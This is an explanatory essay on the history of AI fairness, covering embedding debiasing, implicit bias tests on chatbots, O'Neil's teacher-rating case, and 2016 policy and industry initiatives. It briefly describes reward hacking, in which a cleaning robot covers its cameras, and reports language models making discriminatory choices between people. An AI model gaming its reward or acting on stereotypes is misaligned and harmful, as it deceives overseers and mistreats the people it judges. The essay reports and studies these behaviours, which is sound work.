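Bolukbasi and colleagues favored removing stereotypes from word embeddings. They accepted that an embedding reflects society, but argued that software should at least not amplify its stereotypes, and that debiased vectors might do a little to reduce them. They also accepted that "programmer" being closer to "he" than to "she" could be a useful statistic for some purposes, but given the risks, they preferred to err on the side of neutrality.

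Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were sceptical of debiasing. They argued that an embedding absorbs the whole range of human associations, while debiasing removes only those that somebody has thought to list. Views about which associations count as prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures. The same association can be harmful in one task but necessary in another. A program that evaluates job applicants shouldn't link engineering with men, but a historian using old job advertisements to infer who did the work needs that link.

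They proposed instead to leave the vectors unchanged and control what a system does with them, much as people can learn not to act on their implicit biases. One of their examples was Google Translate, which turned two Turkish sentences with a genderless pronoun into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." A translator built on their principle could keep the statistical association and still offer both pronouns. In 2016 this was only a research programme, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had working code.

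The sceptics made a stronger claim too. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, stated that "bias is meaning" and that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". In the comments, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that "male" is correlated with "doctor" but is not part of what "doctor" means. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a term's meaning is just the expectations people have about its use, though she allowed that saying all bias is meaning might go too far.

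Daumé was right about the ordinary sense of "meaning", but debiasing deletes information whether or not we call it meaning. Once every occupation is equally close to "she" and "he", nobody can use that comparison to estimate how many women do the job. The nearly unchanged benchmark scores don't contradict this, since the benchmarks test general word similarity and analogies, not employment.

### Recovering what debiasing removed

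Gender proved much harder to remove than either side had suggested. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words from the original news embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. After hard debiasing, they used a standard algorithm to sort these words into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time after debiasing, compared with 98.25% before.

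The invented embedding shows why. If we add "receptionist" as (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), it has the same gender part as "nurse", and the similarity between the two words is 0.87. Neutralizing turns "receptionist" into (0, 0.8, 0.6), but its similarity to "nurse" drops only to 0.80. Neither word now leans towards "she", but they are still close to each other. In the real embedding, "nurse" also stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

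Gonen and Goldberg argued that these links between neutral words matter more than the famous analogies, which they called "party tricks". A program trained on biased hiring decisions can learn to penalize some stereotypically female words and extend the penalty to the rest, without using the word "she". Barocas and Selbst had described this proxy problem in hiring data. The experiments show that the information is available to a program, but not that any particular program would use it.

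Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were right to warn that prejudice could return through proxies. But the same results weaken their other objection, that debiasing damages meaning. If a simple classifier can recover most of what debiasing deleted, the damage can't be large.

The analogies have a separate problem. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual programs for solving them are barred from returning any word in the question, so they can't complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues lifted the restriction, the program returned "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" for the question about computer programmers.

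The restriction also produces the good answers, so it doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without it, "man is to king as woman is to" tends to give "king", and accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%. But "homemaker" was only the best answer among the words allowed, which is weaker evidence of bias than the title of the 2016 paper suggests. The pair generator behind the 19% figure doesn't return identical words either, and its output varied with technical settings. For "doctor" it gave "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "doctors", depending on vocabulary size and how similar the two words had to be.

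Researchers who expect bias can also find it by mistake. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper whose authors reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had entered the query backwards, and the embedding had returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Nissim and colleagues objected to using analogies to measure bias, but they still thought that embeddings encode human biases, and cited WEAT as part of the evidence.

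### From embeddings to chatbots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also represent words as vectors, but outsiders often can't inspect a commercial model's vectors. Developers also train the models further to avoid offensive answers, a process called alignment. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore tested what eight models wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4 showed almost no bias on an existing test of ambiguous questions about social groups, correctly answering 98% of the time that it lacked enough information.

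One test for stereotypes in language models gives a model a list of words and tells it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. If Julia gets 3 out of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 out of 7 office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The models tested showed stereotypes on 19 of the 21 topics. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

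A prompt like this gives a model only the stereotype to go on, so Bai and colleagues also asked for decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The bias was smaller when it considered one person at a time, and it said yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science.

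When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings were in its context when it made the decision, which may have strengthened the link. Bai and colleagues also warned against comparing their scores with human IAT results, for much the same reasons that apply to WEAT.

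A medical study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, used versions of both tests. About 66% of the models' valid decisions followed a discriminatory pattern, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In one case, ChatGPT-4o had to choose which of two patients would follow medical advice, and it chose John, who was white, over Marcus, who was Black. Doctors rarely have to make such a choice, so the 66% is not an estimate of how often a model would mistreat a patient.

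Alignment may even make the hidden associations worse. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that aligned models showed more implicit bias than unaligned ones. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned models did not represent race early in their internal processing, so the safeguards against racist answers were probably not triggered. This lends some support to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' criticism of debiasing as "fairness through blindness". Bai and colleagues likewise doubted that a model with no associations would be desirable, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

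The 2016 proposal to control how a system acts on its associations now has some experimental support too. Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word test to four families of models, with and without reasoning, on 15 stereotypes.

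| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most informative, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off within one model. The GPT row compares two different models, which may differ in other ways. All of them are more than a year old.

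Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral but tends to appear near bad things, such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations in any of the models, so it probably doesn't suppress learned associations in general. More likely, GPT and Claude apply their training about stereotypes when they can reason before answering. Apsel and Jones only tested word associations, and a model that pairs words more evenly might still give Ben the management workshop.

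## What did Weapons of Math Destruction, the White House and the new organisations propose?

Debiasing is an attempt to repair a model and keep it in use. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who had wanted the White House's May report to cover more real harms, thought some models shouldn't be in use at all. Her book, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, appeared in September 2016, two months after the first AI Now symposium and a few weeks before both the Partnership on AI and a second White House report. The people behind these projects focused on who should check automated systems and what should happen when one is wrong, and spent little time on which statistic should be equal between groups.

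### O'Neil's three tests

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O’Neil (2016) gives that name to models that combine opacity, scale and damage. A model is opaque if people can't see how it scores them or don't know that it exists. It has scale if it affects a great many people or could grow to do so, and it does damage if it hurts many of the people it scores.

Her main example comes from the public schools of Washington, D.C., which introduced a system for rating teachers in 2009. For some teachers, half of the rating came from a value-added model. Such a model predicts each pupil's test score, largely from earlier scores, and attributes the difference between the predicted and actual scores to the teacher. In 2011 the district fired 206 teachers with low ratings. One was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and her pupils' parents.

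Wysocki suspected that her pupils' earlier scores were false. Many came from a school where 29% of pupils read at an "advanced" level, five times the district average, yet some struggled with simple sentences. Journalists later found unusual numbers of corrected answers on tests at 41 schools, including that one. Teachers there had a motive to cheat, since they could earn a bonus of up to $8,000 for good results and lose their jobs for bad ones.

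Suppose a pupil's real level is 50 points, but somebody corrects her wrong answers on the test and her recorded score is 65. The model then predicts 65 for the following year. Her new teacher does well and brings her up to 55, but the model records a loss of 10 points instead of a gain of 5.

Even if the test scores were honest, chance would still affect teachers' ratings, because a class has only 25 or 30 pupils. If pupils' results typically differ from the predictions by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher, the average for a class of 25 will typically be off by 15/√25 = 3 points. If the real differences between teachers are also about 3 points, half of the variance in their scores is due to luck. O'Neil's essay for New America, *Alien Algorithms* (2016), reports that some teachers got two value-added scores in one year because they taught two classes, and that for a quarter of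 them the scores were more than 40 points apart on a scale of 100. This is better evidence against the model than Wysocki's case, which might have been an unlucky exception.

The model seems to meet all three tests. A mathematics teacher who asked how it worked spent months seeking an answer and was then told to wait for a technical report. More than half of the states used value-added models by 2016. Wysocki lost her job, although she found another within days in a richer district in Virginia.

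Mathematica, the firm that built the model, published a reply by one of its developers. He pointed out that only about 20% of the district's teachers received value-added scores and that the district had since cut their weight from 50% to 35%. He also rejected O'Neil's description of the model as "a fiercely guarded corporate secret", saying the firm had published five technical reports on it and gave away very similar code. He was defending his own work, but anyone can check whether the reports exist, and O'Neil's description looks wrong. Even so, a technical report wouldn't have helped Wysocki much, because she needed someone to correct the previous year's scores. A district official conceded that the evidence of cheating was "suggestive" but maintained that she had been treated fairly.

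O'Neil also complained that the district never found out whether the teachers it fired were bad. The developer answered that classroom observations would show if a value-added model was consistently wrong. That may be true of a model that is wrong about everyone, but it doesn't protect individual teachers like Wysocki, whom the district fired even though her reviews conflicted with her score.

The book sometimes blames the software for what officials did. O'Neil writes that Wysocki's score left the district "with no choice but to fire her", but the district had chosen how much the score would count and had set the cutoff. Technology Liberation Front (2018) objects in a review that she gives algorithms too much agency and so misses the politics behind them.

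O'Neil also applies her tests to the LSI–R, a risk score for offenders that at least 24 states used. Its questionnaire asks about a prisoner's first encounter with the police and about friends and relatives with criminal records. She grants that such scores can make sentences more consistent. But a judge wouldn't let a prosecutor use a brother's criminal record against a defendant, so she thinks giving it any weight in sentencing is unjust, however well it predicts. This objection would apply even to a score with perfect calibration and equal error rates. She adds that a high score can lead to a longer sentence, which may make the person more likely to reoffend, and the new offence then counts as a correct prediction.

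The most serious objection to O'Neil's tests is that they don't compare a model with what it replaces. Schrag (2017), in *Review of Weapons of math destruction*, admired the book but was uneasy about its implications for teacher evaluation. Schools had turned to test data partly because people had good reasons to distrust classroom observations, and psychologists have shown that even experts make poor predictions. Human judgement has also produced plenty of injustice. He still leaned towards O'Neil's view because algorithms deprive people of the chance to confront whoever is judging them, and value-added models equate high test scores with a good education.

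In her essay, O'Neil complained that people adopt algorithms without confirming that they are better than the previous system. That comparison would have made a good fourth test. She recommended giving up on teacher-scoring models for at least a decade or two. For other important decisions, she wanted tools for auditing algorithms, modelled on experiments in which researchers send employers equally good résumés with Black-sounding and white-sounding names.

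### The AI Now symposium

The AI Now symposium in New York on 7 July 2016 was one of five public workshops on AI that the White House held with universities and other partners that year. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), its chairs were Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts met privately during the day and a public programme followed in the evening, both on inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. Crawford asked who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they work and who would face the risks.

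Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was too little of it, because productivity was growing too slowly.

The symposium's report, published in September, called for research on how to measure the fairness and errors of AI systems before and after release, and for ways to notify and compensate people when a system harms them. It also recommended involving affected communities in design, updating labour standards for workplaces that AI helps to manage, and bringing more kinds of people and disciplines into the field. Researchers who test a website with invented users may break its terms of service, and some feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The report's most specific recommendation was for the government to clarify that this law and the Digital Millennium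 Copyright Act don't restrict research into AI accountability, a protection that O'Neil's audits would have needed.

AI Now became a research centre at New York University the following year and made stronger demands. In an October 2017 report, it called on core public institutions, such as the criminal justice system, to stop using "black box" predictive systems (AI Now Institute, 2017). The institute has since left the university, and its recent work is mostly about the power of large AI companies.

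### The White House reports of October and December

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, covers fairness and safety in the same chapter. The council considered them technically related because in both, developers try to prevent unintended results and to produce evidence that they have succeeded.

One of its examples, from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, shows how a model can be unfair even when its developers are not prejudiced and its data is representative. A company trains a model to detect false names, and the model learns to treat unique first names as suspicious. This works for most of the population, but a small ethnic minority with its own first names will have more unique ones because there are fewer people to share them, so the model will wrongly flag its members more often.

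Another example is a photo-captioning model that labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. Its developers had found it accurate on a high percentage of photos in testing, but an average can hide a rare and terrible mistake. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore recommended writing a long list of bad outcomes and building a specialised test for each. Like debiasing, these tests only cover problems somebody has thought to list.

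The council made two main recommendations on fairness:

- Federal agencies that use AI for important decisions about individuals should take extra care to verify that the systems are effective and fair.
- Agencies that fund state and local governments should review the terms of their grants, so that AI products bought with the money are sufficiently transparent and have evidence of effectiveness and fairness behind them.

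The recommendation on grants mattered more for criminal justice, because states and counties run most American courts. But a county that bought a risk score with its own money could have ignored the recommendation. The council also didn't define fairness. It cited ProPublica's COMPAS story as evidence of apparent bias and left out Northpointe's reply, so an agency following its advice wouldn't have known whether COMPAS should pass or fail.

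The council wanted AI specialists and safety professionals to build a mature field of AI safety engineering, drawing on experience with aircraft, power plants and bridges. It also wanted universities to teach ethics, security, privacy and safety as part of computer science. It thought that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away, and that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not those worries were justified. This argument depends heavily on having decades to prepare, which far fewer AI researchers would now take for granted.

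On 20 December 2016, a month before the administration left office, the Executive Office of the President published a separate report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. It cites estimates that automation threatened 9% to 47% of jobs over the next decade or two. The range is wide partly because the high estimate treats whole occupations as open to automation, while the low one looks at the tasks within each job. The office expected lower-paid and less-educated workers to suffer most. It recommended investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and helping workers who lose their jobs, for example with stronger unemployment insurance.

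Federal policy on discrimination has since moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed such rules from its own regulations for recipients of federal money, the group that the 2016 recommendation on grants was meant to reach. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but they can expect little help from the federal government.

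### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a joint non-profit organisation. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that the partnership aimed to improve public understanding of AI and formulate best practices. Its interim chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

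The founders adopted eight principles, which McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) describes as a way to promote responsible development. Among other things, members agreed to spread the benefits of AI widely, protect privacy and security, make systems that people can understand, and oppose uses that violate human rights. These aims are reasonable but so general that a company could sign up without changing any product.

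The Partnership on AI was open to the objection that the industry was setting its own terms. The companies were investing heavily in AI, and Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reports that they were also funding the Partnership, with an undisclosed sum over several years. The founders said it would be "fiercely independent". In their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board and give them as many seats as the companies. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* adds that the Partnership would publish its research under an open licence and would not lobby governments.

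The founders opened the Partnership on AI to others. Apple joined in January 2017, and by 2019 there were more than 100 partners, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. But companies with seats on the board didn't have to follow the advice they helped to write.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now was only one member among many, and it had come to favour outright bans on some uses of facial recognition, which a body that includes the companies was unlikely to endorse. But it had seen the Partnership from the inside, and its complaint was about something the founders had promised. The Partnership has continued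 to publish voluntary guidance, including guidelines in 2023 on AI-generated media and on releasing large models.

AI Now also had corporate connections, since both of its founders worked for companies in the Partnership. Unlike the Partnership, they started from the people affected by AI.

### Fairness and safety researchers

In *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article published in June 2016, two weeks before the symposium, Crawford criticised the attention going to superintelligence. Warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and she called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. She argued that rich white men might see a future superintelligence as the biggest risk, but people who already faced bias had more immediate threats.

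Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) accepts that the present harms need attention but argues that Crawford's argument doesn't answer Bostrom's. An enormous disaster can be worth working to prevent even if its chance is small, and who worries about it doesn't affect how likely it is. Crawford's argument is stronger if the claim is about attention and money, which are limited. Even then, someone would have to show that money for superintelligence research would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination.

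Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made a more constructive version of the argument that October in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature*. They again objected that fears about the future were distracting researchers from systems already in use. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which would study how an AI system affects the people and institutions around it at every stage, from design to use. For a court's risk score, such a study would examine not only error rates but also how the police had collected the data and what judges did with the scores.

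Safety researchers were less hostile, but they mostly left fairness to others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour. Its main example is a cleaning robot that may cover its cameras if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, a failure called reward hacking. A list of related problems near the end includes privacy, transparency and fairness, with a single question on fairness: "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?"

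Still, the two subjects overlap. If teachers in Washington did correct their pupils' tests, they did much the same thing as the robot, by producing the high scores that officials rewarded without teaching the children to read. Using arrests to stand in for crime is a related mistake, because the designers measure something convenient instead of what they care about.

Another of the paper's examples is a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Everyone agrees that it shouldn't, and the difficulty is getting it to avoid doing so. With COMPAS, however, people disagreed about what the score should do, and better control over the software wouldn't have settled that.

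The two groups sometimes worked together. Amodei spoke at one of the White House workshops. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the Partnership, which Conn (2016) called exciting. In January 2017 the Partnership's new outside directors included Amodei and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. But the division of labour lasted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda, strongly supports work on fairness but leaves it out for reasons of scope.
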